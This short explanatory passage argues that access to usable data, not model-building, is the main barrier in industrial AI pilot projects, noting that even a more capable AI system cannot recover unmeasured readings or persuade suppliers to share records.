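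Getting usable data can be slower than writing the model. HASH found that access to such data was the most consistent barrier to its pilot projects. Some factory machines keep their records only on the machine, and some suppliers refuse to share theirs for commercial reasons. A much more capable AI system could write a better model from the same records and suggest where to put new sensors. But it could not recover a shipment's temperature if nobody had measured it, and someone would still have to persuade suppliers to share their records.
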